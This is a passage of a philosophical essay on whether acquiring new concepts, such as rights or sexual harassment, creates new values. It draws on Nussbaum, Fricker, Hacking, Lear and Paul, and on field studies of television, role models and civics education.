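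The concept also can't explain the whole change in Vasanti, because other things in her life changed too. Nussbaum says that Vasanti was especially inclined to accept the abuse before her husband's vasectomy, when she thought she might still have children. Nussbaum (2012) adds that she could take reading and writing classes run by SEWA, an organisation for self-employed women. Haslanger (2023), in *Situated Knowledge and Situated Values*, argues that people's desires and commitments depend on their material conditions as well as on the meanings available to them, and that people can change the conditions and the meanings together. If farmers gave chickens enough drugs, for example, people might stop thinking of chicken as food. It would be hard to say how much of any change in their desires came from the new way of thinking and how much from the drugs.

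Nussbaum's second case is Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't protest. Nussbaum thinks Jayamma lacked the concept of herself as a person with rights that others could violate. But Nussbaum also says Jayamma saw no point in getting upset about something she couldn't change, which is a different explanation. If it is right, a realistic prospect of equal pay might have been enough to make her complain, without any new concept.

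In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government, kept flies off their food and washed more often. Much of this could be ordinary learning. They must always have wanted their children to be well, and now they knew more about what made children ill. The demands on the government are more likely to reflect a new want. Feinberg says that a person with an unmet need has a kind of claim against the world, even if nobody in particular has a duty to meet it. After the programme, the women held the local government responsible for meeting their needs.

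A concept of injustice can also make people suffer more. Nussbaum begins her chapter with a story by Rabindranath Tagore, in which a wife explains that neglect doesn't hurt people who think little of themselves, because it doesn't seem unjust to them. In Constantin's model, the same squalid room would get a lower score once the wife had the concept of injustice. Counting both injustice and discomfort differs from the double counting in the soup example, because each can occur without the other. A camper can be uncomfortable without being wronged, and a wife in a pleasant room might still resent that nobody had asked her where she wanted to live.

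### Carmita Wood's reasons for leaving

In 1974 Carmita Wood quit her job as an administrative assistant in a physics laboratory at Cornell University. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) describes how a distinguished professor there kept touching her, and how the stress gave her chronic pain in her arm. She had applied for a transfer without success. When she claimed unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left, and she could say only that her reasons were personal. The New York Department of Labor denied her claim and then her appeal.

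The next year, Wood asked a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's feminist group for help. Every woman in the group had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting, and they needed a name for what had happened to them so they could advertise it. Someone suggested "sexual harassment".

In *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (2006) and *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker calls Wood's difficulty with the official a hermeneutical injustice. A person suffers this injustice when she can't make an important experience intelligible, partly because people like her have had too little say in forming the concepts that everyone uses. Wood could have said that the professor made her uncomfortable, but that description also fits minor annoyances, such as a colleague's humming.

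Wood wanted the professor to stop, and tried to get away from him, before anyone had the term. She also appealed against the official's decision, so unlike Feinberg's citizens she knew how to claim something as her due. Even the group's wish to protest in public came before the name. Ferguson notes in *What Are Hermeneutical Resources?* that philosophers most often treat gaps of this kind as missing words, concepts or styles of expression. Here the women seem to have had the concept before the word, as soon as they saw that their experiences were alike. Fricker suggests that Wood hadn't fully understood her own experience either, but as Clanchy points out, this is hard to reconcile with Wood's choice of a feminist group to help her.

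The concept made it possible to have desires about a whole class of conduct. Without it, Wood could have wanted the university to dismiss her professor, but she couldn't have wanted a rule against sexual harassment. Lawyers soon began to argue for one. In 1986 the US Supreme Court held that sexual harassment could violate the ban on sex discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Although the conduct was very old, somebody had to conceive of the legal claim before a court could recognise it.

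Wood's interest in making herself understood was partly instrumental. Clanchy observes that if the state had paid everyone a generous basic income, it wouldn't have mattered to Wood whether the official understood why she left. But the women at the meeting were asking for people to recognise the conduct and stop it, and a basic income would not have given them that.

Another of Fricker's examples shows that a new concept can matter a great deal without bringing a new value. In the late 1960s, Wendy Sanford went to a women's discussion group and heard about postnatal depression for the first time. Within forty-five minutes, she realised that what she and her husband had blamed on her was partly physiological and partly a result of isolation. The illness had existed before she knew of it. Learning of it gave her reason to stop blaming herself and to look for different help, but her desire to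 be well may not have changed.

### New kinds of person

Some concepts give people new ways to be. In his essay *Making Up People* (1986), the philosopher Ian Hacking considers Jean-Paul Sartre's famous example of a Paris waiter who plays at being a waiter a little too eagerly. A medieval serf who carried food to his lady's table could not have chosen to be this kind of waiter. Hacking remarks that the serf couldn't have chosen to be lord of the manor either, but that this was impossible in a different way. The serf had seen a lord and could wish to be one, but he couldn't wish to be a Paris waiter because he had no idea of one.

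Hacking's argument relies on Anscombe's view that people act intentionally only under some description. For example, a man moving a lever up and down may be intentionally pumping water, and may also be intentionally poisoning the household if he knows the water is contaminated. If intentions depend on descriptions, new descriptions allow people to intend new things. Microbes behave the same way whatever we call them, but people can find out how others classify them and then live up to the category, resist it, or change what it means.

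One of Hacking's examples is the homosexual as a kind of person, which some historians date to the late nineteenth century, although sex between men is far older. Doctors and lawyers did much of the early labelling, and the people they labelled later used the category to demand rights. A man in 1700 could love another man and want to live with him, but if the late date is right, he could not have wanted other people to accept him *as* a homosexual. Other historians think some men saw themselves as a distinct kind long before the late nineteenth century, which would make that desire older but still dependent on the concept. Hacking doubted that any general account would fit every kind of person.

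New categories also give people something new to avoid. Clanchy argues that people can have an interest in others not thinking of them as members of certain kinds. For example, before 1975 the professor at Cornell could have worried about a scandal, but not about whether he was a sexual harasser.

### Courage without war

The change claim also covers losing a concept. The philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear discusses something close to such a loss in *Radical Hope* (2006). Among the Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains, a warrior won honour by counting coup. He might touch an armed enemy with a special stick before harming him, or plant the stick in the ground and refuse to retreat past it. By the mid-1880s the buffalo had gone, the Crow had settled on a reservation, and the US government had forbidden war between tribes. Many years later, their chief, Plenty Coups, said that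 after the buffalo went away "nothing happened".

Plenty Coups had in fact farmed and gone to Washington to defend Crow land. Lear suggests that when he said nothing happened, he may have meant that things could no longer happen in the sense that had mattered to the Crow. Even cooking a meal used to count as helping someone get ready to hunt or fight. After the wars ended, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but nothing he did would count as planting a coup-stick, or as failing to. Lear offers this only as a possible reading, and the chief could have been describing grief.

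The Crow had lost the practice that let anyone count coup, but they still had the concept, since Plenty Coups was able to explain it to the white writer who took down his life story. An old warrior could still wish to count coup, much as people wish for immortality, but he couldn't plan to do it.

Courage was harder, because the Crow had taught it to their children through war. Lear thinks that a boyhood dream helped Plenty Coups find a broader idea of courage that could apply to life on the reservation. In the dream, a storm knocked down every tree in a forest except the home of the Chickadee, a bird that learns by listening to others. The tribe's elders took this to mean that white people would take over the plains and that the Crow could keep their land by learning from other people's mistakes. Facing that future without giving up could then be brave, although it involved no fighting.

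Whether the Crow kept their old value depends on what they had valued. If they admired people who took risks for something worthwhile, then Plenty Coups applied the same standard to new risks. If they valued counting coup for its own sake, nothing replaced it. A warrior in 1860 might never have had a reason to distinguish the two. Yudkowsky's rescue of warmth was easier, because physicists could identify what had been warming people all along. The Crow could not discover what courage would be without war, so someone had to propose an answer and others had to accept it.

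Lear's title refers to hope for something good that one doesn't yet have the concepts to understand. Such hope fits the dependence claim, but only barely. Plenty Coups could hope for "whatever good life is still possible for us", just as a patient in 1900 could hope for whatever would cure an infection.

### Whether people with different concepts can disagree

Constantin also concludes from her model that people can disagree about values only where they share an ontology, since each agent's values are attached to that agent's own concepts. In her view, two people disagree if one cares about X more than the other does, but if one of them has no concept of X, they are only seeing the world in ways alien to each other.

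This is right about X itself. A citizen of Nowheresville has no opinion about how important rights are for Feinberg to disagree with. But the two may still disagree about what to do. Suppose the town with the telescope shares a budget with a neighbouring town that has never thought of other worlds. The neighbour values knowledge and comfort exactly as the first town does, so the towns agree about the value of everything they both have concepts of. But the first town will vote for the telescope and its neighbour will vote for the road.

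The American philosopher Charles Stevenson called this sort of conflict "disagreement in attitude". If two friends have decided to dine together, and one wants a restaurant with music while the other can't stand music, they disagree even if they share every belief about the restaurants. To disagree in this way, people need some options in common, but they don't need to share all their concepts.

Iris Murdoch thought that a difference in concepts could itself be a moral disagreement. In *Vision and Choice in Morality* (1956), she objected to the idea, then common among British philosophers, that people first agree on the facts and then choose different principles. She thought that moral differences are often differences of vision, in which people see different worlds. On her view, moral disagreements would often be about Constantin's "alien ways" of seeing. Someone who sees the wages at Jayamma's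 kiln as discrimination differs morally from someone who sees them as the way things are, even if the second person has never heard of discrimination.

Murdoch's best-known example, from *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), involves a smaller change. A woman thinks her son has married beneath him and finds his wife vulgar and childish. Over time she looks again, more fairly, and comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple and youthful. She has changed her mind about something important, though she treated her daughter-in-law impeccably throughout. She presumably knew the words "simple" and "youthful" all along, so she kept the same concepts but applied them differently. People can therefore differ in vision even when they share an ontology.

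They can also start with the same feelings and end up with different concepts. *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, suggests that people sometimes explain a strong attraction or aversion by supposing a metaphysical essence behind it, and then endorse whatever that essence implies, even beyond the values they began with. Two people who hate seeing a man robbed might explain their aversion differently, one by the victim's rights and the other by the harm to him. They will agree about most robberies, but if a hungry walker takes an apple that the owner would never have missed, only the first will object. If this is right, the concept has produced a want that was not part of the original feeling.

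A dispute can also be about which concept to use. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell discuss an argument about whether Secretariat, a racehorse, was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Suppose one person uses "athlete" for any animal that excels at a sport, and the other uses it only for people. The first can then truly say that Secretariat is an athlete, and the second can truly say that he isn't, without contradicting each other. But they plainly disagree. Plunkett and Sundell think the two disagree about how to use the word, which matters because we give athletes a kind of admiration that we don't give to fast machines.

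They call an exchange like this a metalinguistic negotiation. It belongs to what *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett 2020) calls conceptual ethics, which includes the study of which concepts we should use and why. Its introduction lists four responses to a defective concept: live with it, abandon it, improve it, or replace it. Disputes like this have arisen over the concept of a right. *Feinberg's Two Concepts of Rights* (2005) argues that Feinberg's theory of what rights are conflicts with his account of who can have them, and that he was using two concepts. According to the article, neither logic nor conceptual analysis can show which concept is correct, and the choice depends on competing values.

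If so, people can disagree about values partly by having different concepts, which is nearly the opposite of Constantin's conclusion. She could reply that the two sides still need something in common. The people arguing about the horse both care about whom we admire, and without some such shared concern they would have nothing to negotiate. This seems right, but sharing a concern requires much less than sharing an ontology.

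Treating moral disputes this way raises a more serious difficulty. If someone told Vasanti that her argument with the police was about how to use the word "rights", she might well say that it was about women being beaten. Plunkett and Sundell can answer that people often negotiate over words without noticing, and that a dispute over a word can have serious consequences, because the police act on some descriptions and ignore others. But her reply may also show that she thinks the police have missed a fact about rights.

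### Discovered or made

Moral realists think there is such a fact and that it doesn't depend on what anyone believes. On their view, Vasanti's husband was violating her rights throughout the years when neither of them thought so. Feinberg's account allows for this, because a person can have a claim without knowing it. Ordinary moral thinking seems to allow for it as well. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of an apple pie that has been divided unfairly, though nobody eating it realises. If realists are right, moral rights are more like planets than they first appeared, and people make only the laws. This would also explain why reformers usually say that society had been wrong, not just that its tastes have changed.

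Constructivists think that moral truths depend in some way on the people who value things. Sharon Street, for example, holds that what is valuable for a person is whatever follows from that person's own values, given the facts. People can still be wrong about what is valuable for them, because they often fail to see what follows. Vasanti already thought that the abuse was bad, and a constructivist could say that she would have condemned it as a wrong if she had thought through everything else she cared about. Constructivists can also easily explain why new moral concepts tend to come from discussion groups and political movements rather than from the kind of observation that reveals new planets.

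Constructivists have difficulty with a society whose values really do imply that wives have no claims against their husbands. Street accepts that different sets of values could have different moral implications. Christine Korsgaard, another constructivist, hopes to avoid this by arguing that anyone who values anything must value humanity, in themselves and in others. Realists have to explain how people discover moral facts, which can't be observed the way planets can. They sometimes point out that countries with very different histories now endorse similar rights. But many constitutions written since 1948 drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the agreement is partly the result of copying and is weaker evidence than if the countries had reached it independently.

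A realist could also deny that Vasanti acquired a new value, since she may always have wanted people to treat her as they should and only learned what that involved. Michael Smith has criticised a similar picture of good people. He says that someone who cares about their children only because it is right to do so has made a fetish of morality, since good people care about their children directly. Vasanti could likewise have learned that she had rights and come to care about them directly, in which case the value was new to her even if the rights were not. A constructivist can accept that a community might invent rights entirely to serve an old want for safety, without gaining a new value. To find out whether Vasanti gained one, we would have to know whether she would have been satisfied if the beatings had stopped but nobody had ever admitted that they were wrong.

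## What studies of exposure to new ideas show

Some researchers have compared people exposed to a new idea with similar people who weren't, a comparison that a single life story like Vasanti's doesn't allow. The spread of television has helped them do this, because the signal often reached one town years before the next.

When people in such a study start to act differently, at least three things could have changed. They may have gained a concept. They may have already had the concept but changed their minds about what is possible or normal. Or they may have come to want something for its own sake that they didn't want before. The change claim requires that gaining the concept caused this new desire.

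### Small families on the screen

Brazilian women had on average 6.3 children in 1960 and 2.3 in 2000, although the government had no policy of reducing births. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) asked whether soap operas, or *novelas*, had contributed to the decline. One network, Globo, made nearly all of them. In 115 novelas that Globo showed between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. This was partly because a plot about four or five families is hard to manage if the families are large.

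Globo's signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. The researchers looked at how births in each area changed after the signal arrived, allowing for the national trend and for differences in wealth, schooling and medical staff. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes the result from the published version. The signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average, from about 100 births per thousand women to about 95. About 1.6 extra years of schooling per woman would have had a similar effect.

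Globo reached richer areas first, and richer women tend to have fewer children. But La Ferrara and colleagues found no fall in births before the signal arrived, and no significant effect from a rival network that mostly showed Mexican and American programmes. So the novelas themselves probably reduced births.

The novelas can hardly have lowered births by introducing the concept of a small family, which Brazilians already had. In the working paper, the effect was not significant for women under 25 and was largest for those aged 35 to 44, so viewers seem to have stopped having children sooner rather than started later. They may have changed their minds about what small families are like. In a 1994 focus group, women put together pictures of television families and ordinary families. The television families were small, rich and happy, and the ordinary ones were poor and unhappy, with more children.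 Births also fell more in the years after novelas about people moving up in the world. A woman who has fewer children because she thinks small families do better may want the same things for her children as her mother did. Another woman might simply have come to prefer a small family. We can't distinguish these cases using the census, which recorded births but not attitudes.

A third viewer might keep the same preferences and only think that the neighbours have changed theirs. Something like this seems to have happened in Rwanda. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Elizabeth Levy Paluck compared people there who listened to a radio soap opera about reconciliation with people who listened to one about health. She reports that the reconciliation programme did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it changed what they thought other people expected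 and some of their behaviour. A change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a change in values, even when a story caused the change.

The Brazilian study found one desire that depended on something new. In areas with the signal, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular names for newborns included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% in other areas. These names tended to be unusual, and parents couldn't have wanted to give their child a name they had never heard. That fits the dependence claim, but parents may have chosen the name because the character was glamorous, and they could have admired that glamour whatever the character was called.

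### Six reasons for a beating

In *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster used a survey that included questions about attitudes and covered 2,700 households in 180 Indian villages each year from 2001 to 2003. During those years, 21 of the villages got cable television for the first time. According to NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), women in those villages reported more autonomy, accepted wife-beating in fewer situations, and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. Most of these changes happened within a year of cable's arrival.

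In *All You Need is Cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) reanalysed the same data and gave separate results for each of the six reasons the survey listed for beating a wife.

| Reason | Change in the share of women who accept it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Her husband suspects her of being unfaithful | +1.3 |
| She misuses household money | −5.4 |
| She shows disrespect | −2.8 |
| She leaves home without telling him | +1.6 |
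| She neglects the children | −3.6 |
| She cooks badly | −7.1 |

Only the changes for money, children and cooking are statistically significant. Together, all six changes amount to a drop of 0.16 in the average number of reasons a woman accepted.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones found practically no change in the share of women who rejected all six reasons for a beating. The women seem to have decided that some offences were too small to deserve a beating. If they had learned to think of a beating as a violation of their rights, as Vasanti did, one would expect them to reject all six reasons. This finding makes it less likely that cable taught many women a new concept of a right, though someone can believe in a right and still allow exceptions to it.

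The replication's other findings were more contentious. Jensen and Oster had described the second reason as the wife's family failing to give expected money or jewellery. But a suspected dowry murder was in the news in Tamil Nadu at the time, so the interviewers asked about misused household money instead. The replication found that without this question, the total falls from 0.161 to 0.107 and is only marginally significant. It also found almost no effect on women with no schooling, who made up 54% of the sample. For them, the estimated change in the number of accepted reasons was −0.32 + 0.26 = −0.06. Because only 21 villages changed their access to cable, Iversen and Palmer-Jones warn that even the significant results could be false positives.

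In the World Bank's *How scientific are scientific replications?*, the economist Berk Özler criticised an earlier version of the replication. He counted 54 tests in one table, so some differences between groups would probably have looked significant by chance. He also called it data mining to drop the question with one of the strongest effects. He quotes Jensen and Oster's reply that they had tried 18 ways of building the index and that the result lost significance in only one. Staff at 3ie, which funded the replication, wrote on the World Bank blog that it neither proved nor disproved the original study.

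Özler's complaint about the 54 tests is fair, but it is reasonable to leave out a question that the original paper misdescribed, at least as a check. Jensen and Oster's general finding has held up better than their estimate of its size or any claim that it applied to everyone.

Neither side can say whether the women's values changed. A woman who tells an interviewer that bad cooking doesn't justify a beating might have come to object to such beatings, or she might now think they are unusual because she has seen families on television in which nobody is beaten for bad cooking. In the earlier version, *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones found that autonomy rose specifically in households without a television. That could be a change in what the village considered normal, but many of these women watched television elsewhere.

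### Seeing someone like oneself

A 1993 Indian law allowed a cleaner comparison by reserving the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women. For *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, Beaman, Duflo and colleagues (2012) collected 8,453 surveys from adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages. Parents generally had higher ambitions for sons than for daughters. In villages where the post had been reserved for women for two election cycles, this gap was 25% smaller than in villages where it had never been reserved. The gap between boys' and girls' own ambitions was 32% smaller.

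The girls' behavior also changed. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials of anti-poverty policies, boys in villages without a reserved post were 6% more likely than girls to attend school, and girls did 79 minutes more housework a day than boys. After two cycles of female leadership, the schooling gap had disappeared and the housework gap had shrunk by 18 minutes.

The villages required to have a woman leader were chosen at random, so these results can't be due to those villages being richer or more liberal. Beaman and colleagues also found no change in young women's job opportunities, so they think the leaders mainly served as role models.

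The villagers already had the concept of a woman in power. Indira Gandhi had been prime minister for about fifteen years, and most of the parents must have heard of her. Even if they hadn't, one term with a woman in charge of the council would have been enough to teach them the concept. Yet in an article for the IMF (2013), the researchers say that voters' opinions of women leaders improved only after repeated exposure. People usually need to see something more than once to judge how well it works, which suggests that what changed was a belief about what women could do.

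Parents may always have wanted their daughters to do as well as possible and only revised their idea of what was possible. But the survey also found that fewer parents in these villages thought in-laws should decide a daughter's occupation but not a son's. This looks more like a change of value, because it concerns who should choose, and a parent who thinks a girl capable of anything could hold either view. Even so, some parents may have left the choice to the in-laws only because they saw no alternative.

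Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2014) had a similar idea about role models in rural Ethiopia. They suspected that poor farmers overlook some ways to improve their lives. For *The Future in Mind*, they randomly invited some villagers to watch documentaries about people from similar communities who had done well in farming or small business without help from the government or a charity. Others watched an Ethiopian entertainment programme, and a third group only answered the survey. The researchers needed the entertainment group because an evening in front of a screen might have cheered people up whatever was showing.

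Six months later, the people who had seen the documentaries had higher aspirations, had changed how they saved and borrowed, and had more of their children in school. Aspirations hadn't risen in the other two groups. The survey measured aspirations by asking what levels of income, wealth, social status and children's education people hoped to reach. Someone who used to hope for two oxen and now hopes for four doesn't necessarily care more about oxen relative to everything else. The effect was larger for people whose aspirations were higher to begin with, as one would expect if the films mainly showed people how to get something they already wanted.

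The films may have added to some viewers' ontologies, if it had never occurred to them that a farmer could also run a shop, for example. But each film presented an idea together with a person who had made it work. To separate the effect of the idea from the effect of seeing it succeed, the researchers would have needed another group who watched someone try the same thing and fail.

### What a council can do and what it should do

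Constantin's civil rights example suggests testing what people ask for after they learn about their rights. Jessica Gottlieb (2016) ran a similar experiment in Mali, reported in *Greater Expectations*. She randomly assigned some of 95 localities to receive a civics course about what local government can and should do for its citizens. She expected people who had underestimated their government to start holding it to a higher standard. In survey experiments after the course, people seemed more willing to vote against politicians who performed badly. Villagers were also more likely to challenge their leaders at a town meeting.

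Unlike the television studies, this one taught people directly about what others owed them and then recorded a demand. But the course covered both what those others could do and what they should do. Suppose a villager thinks the council has 10 million francs and should spend half of it on wells and schools. He expects 5 million francs' worth. If he learns that the council has 30 million, he will expect 15 million and may well ask at a meeting where the money went, even though he still thinks the council should spend half.

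What people ask for also depends on what they risk by asking. In another paper on the Malian course, Gottlieb discusses why information might widen the gap between men and women in civic participation, as the course appears to have done. A woman who speaks up at a meeting run by men may suffer for it, so her silence is weak evidence of what she wants. It would therefore be odd to infer from the wider gap that the women had learned to care less about wells than the men had.

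### Where blue ends

In all these studies, a new idea came with new information about the world. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes how a concept shifted with hardly any such information. Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and said whether each dot was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots fell from half to 6% after the first 200 dots. These participants started to call dots blue that they would have called purple earlier.

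The shift happened even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they asked people to be consistent and offered to pay them for it. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

The dot experiment has little bearing on values, but the researchers got similar results with threatening faces and with proposals for scientific studies. Participants judged the proposals as if they sat on an ethics committee. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they started to reject milder ones that they would have allowed at the start, although nobody had argued with them about ethics or told them anything new about the harm such studies do.

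Suppose someone grades study proposals from 1 (harmless) to 10 (outrageous) and at first rejects everything graded 7 or higher, but later rejects everything graded 5 or higher. They may still put the ten grades in the same order, and they would still say that their aim is to reject unethical studies. But they used to prefer a study graded 5 or 6 to no study, and now they prefer no study. The new ranking isn't a conservative extension of the old one, because it reverses a preference between two options they already had.

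However, the participants may have changed only how they used the word "unethical". In a later paper, *Range-Frequency Effects Can Explain and Eliminate Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Levari (2022) argues that people judge each item by where it falls among the others they have seen. Similarly, people in London call a 12°C day warm in January and chilly in July without changing their minds about which temperatures they like. If the participants used "unethical" this way, they may have thought a grade-5 study was exactly as harmful as before. A real committee that called the study unethical would still have blocked it, but the participants weren't deciding whether a real study went ahead, so we don't know whether they would have given anything up to stop it.

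The experiment therefore comes closest to changing a concept without changing beliefs about what is possible. But it moved the boundary of a concept that people already had, and it measured how they sorted things more than what they wanted. The field studies recorded real choices about births, schooling and savings, but the exposure consisted only of seeing what others did and how it turned out, so a change of belief could explain nearly all of their results.

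### Teaching the concept and nothing else

A better test would teach the concept alone. A suitable concept might be that an official who refuses you something owes you reasons. People can deal with officials all their lives without thinking of this, and they could want reasons either to help with an appeal or because they think they are owed them.

The researchers would tell everyone the same stories about people who were refused permits, some with an explanation and some without. One group would practise sorting the stories by whether the official gave the reasons the applicant was owed, until they could sort new stories correctly. The other group would sort them by how long the official took. Both groups would then know the same things about officials, but only the first would have learned the concept. The teachers would have to avoid praising the concept.

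Some weeks later, different staff would invite both groups to apply for a small grant. To keep beliefs about feasibility the same, they would tell every unsuccessful applicant that if they asked for anything further, a lottery would give them a 50% chance of getting it. They would also tell everyone what share of local people care about getting reasons, so that both groups had the same idea of what was normal.

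The researchers would first record what unsuccessful applicants asked for before anyone mentioned reasons, because asking about reasons might give the second group the concept. They could then offer applicants a letter from the official explaining the refusal and measure how much of their attendance fee they would give up for it. The letter would help with an appeal for a randomly chosen half of each group, while for the other half the decision would be final and there would be no more grants.

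*Fertility Decline and Missing Women* uses a similar method to measure what Indian families want. Suppose a couple want at least one son. They have about a 94% chance of getting one if they have four children, but only a 50% chance if they have one child. Planning a smaller family may therefore be enough to make them care a great deal about the sex of their next child. To account for this, the study asks people what mix of boys and girls they would like in a family of a randomly assigned size. In the letter experiment, the researchers would similarly set how useful the letter is instead of leaving people to guess.

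Here are some made-up results, giving the average amount in pounds that people would pay for the letter.

| | Appeal possible | Decision final |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the concept | 9 | 4 |
| Sorted by waiting time | 6 | 1 |

The letter is worth £5 more to both groups when they can appeal, because it can then help them get the grant. Learning the concept adds £3 whether or not they can appeal, so that increase can't be due to the appeal. If both groups had offered £1 when the decision was final, the concept would only have helped people see a use for the letter.

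People might pay even the £3 for another reason, such as curiosity. The researchers could test this by offering some people the same information from a clerk who overheard the decision. If they would pay as much for the clerk's account, they wanted to know what had happened. If they would pay more for the official's letter, they seem to want the official to give them what they are owed, which is close to what Feinberg thought the people of Nowheresville lacked.

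The lesson itself could still influence people, since anyone who spends an hour teaching a concept presumably thinks it matters. A third group could help control for this by spending the hour on a different concept that the teachers treat as equally important, such as whether the official followed the order of the queue. The researchers should also follow up after a year, because a value like the miser's love of money can take much longer than a few weeks to develop.

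## Judging a change of concepts by the values one has now

In the letter experiment, researchers would teach people a concept and later find out whether it had changed what they want. Someone deciding whether to take the lesson has to judge it beforehand, using the values they already have. Constantin thinks an agent should judge every change to its concepts this way. In her model, adding or dropping a concept is an action like any other. The agent predicts what it would do after the change and what would result, then scores those outcomes with its current concepts and values. She adds that an agent following this rule can only change in ways that keep its later values "backwards-compatible" with its earlier ones.

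Constantin's example is a pill that turns you into a sociopath. After taking it, you would be glad to be free of your annoying concerns for other people. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that you now value other people's welfare at 8 and your own peace of mind at 3, and that the pill would increase your peace of mind by one unit and reduce other people's welfare by half a unit. By your present values the pill is worth 3 × 1 − 8 × 0.5 = −1, so you refuse it. The sociopath you would become values peace of mind at 10 and other people's welfare at 0, and would rate the same change at +10. Under Constantin's rule, you judge the pill only by your present values, so the added peace of mind counts for 3 rather than 10.

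The rule gets this case right, and it does so without having to show that the sociopath is mistaken about anything.

### What the rule turns down

Other changes can have the same two numbers. Someone who enjoys life without children might rate becoming a parent at −1 and have good reason to think that, as a parent, they would rate it at +10. Under the rule, they should not have children, even if the 10 were 1,000. That may be the right choice, but many people would think that the parent's later opinion deserves some attention and the sociopath's none, and the rule treats the two alike. Anyone who wants to count the parent's 10 has to explain why the sociopath's 10 shouldn't count too.

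The rule also can't score a good that the agent has no concept of. Suppose that the town from the earlier example has never heard of other planets, and an adviser it trusts predicts that if it studies astronomy, it will buy a telescope instead of building a road. By the town's present values, the telescope scores 2.9 and the road 3.8, so studying astronomy would lower the score by 0.9. The sum leaves out the value the town would come to see in other planets, because the town has no concept of them yet. Under the rule, the town should therefore not study astronomy unless the lessons are worth more than 0.9 to it for some other reason.

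It is also unclear which changes are backwards-compatible. Constantin may mean that the new ranking must be a conservative extension of the old one, keeping every old preference. That would rule out her own example, since learning about planets reverses the town's preference for the road. If she means only that the old concepts must keep their old values, the example is allowed.

Because an agent's concepts and goals depend on each other, Constantin expects it to build up its ontology in rounds. This helps the agent discover goods it has no concept of yet. The town might buy a small telescope to watch for storms, which serves comfort, and then somebody might point it at Saturn. In the next round, the town would have a concept of other worlds and could give it a value. But a town with better weather might never have bought the telescope. The concepts and values an agent ends up with therefore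 depend on which opportunities come first, and the rule provides no way to judge whether one order is better than another.

### Choosing to find out

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses unknown goods at length in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In its first chapter, *Becoming a Vampire*, she imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they love it. They say that life has a meaning it never had before, but that they can't explain this to a mere human. (Modern vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens, so the ethics needn't detain anyone.)

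Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you what something is like and you couldn't have learned this otherwise. It is personally transformative if it changes your core preferences or your sense of who you are. Tasting durian, a pungent Asian fruit, is only epistemically transformative. In a talk for the website Edge, Paul describes choosing between pineapple and durian for breakfast when you have never tried durian. You can't choose by which taste you prefer, because the value of tasting durian is undefined for you. Little depends on the choice of breakfast, but she thinks that choosing to become a vampire or a parent has the same structure and also changes the person who chooses.

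Paul's cases involve concepts as well as sensations. She borrows Frank Jackson's example of Mary, who grows up in a black-and-white room and sees red for the first time when she is let out. Paul says that Mary can then grasp a concept she couldn't grasp before, and can imagine redness in new settings. According to the dependence claim, Mary couldn't have wanted to see red under that concept before her release, though she could have wanted to see whatever colour fire engines are.

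Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little we can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa's example of a mystery box. Nobody can say what looking inside is like, but everyone who looks has a good experience, so it would be reasonable to look. The encyclopedia also mentions Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like.

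Paul replies that people who look in the box because others enjoyed it aren't choosing by what the experience will be like for themselves. In a decision as personal as having a child, she thinks people want to choose authentically, by values they assign themselves. She doesn't reject testimony, but she thinks its usefulness is limited. Testimony from friends who have become vampires has a further problem, because they now have the preferences of vampires, and contented sociopaths would recommend the pill just as warmly.

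Her own answer is that you should choose by whether you want to discover who you will become. This is closer to Constantin's rule than it seems, because the wish to discover things is a present value. The town already values each unit of knowledge at 3, so gaining more than 0.3 units from studying astronomy would outweigh the 0.9 it expects to lose. It can then agree to study without knowing what it will find.

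But curiosity is a poor guide to which changes to choose, since becoming a sociopath would also reveal a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that having a child just to find out what it does to you fails to consider the child. Curiosity also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as emigrating and becoming a parent, since both would reveal something.

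### Deferring to someone more aware

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, accept that Paul's cases are unusual but deny that they make rational choice impossible. In their view, Paul's prospective parent expects awareness growth, the discovery of new possibilities. For example, a new parent may discover a kind of tiredness that they had never thought of and that still lets them function fairly well.

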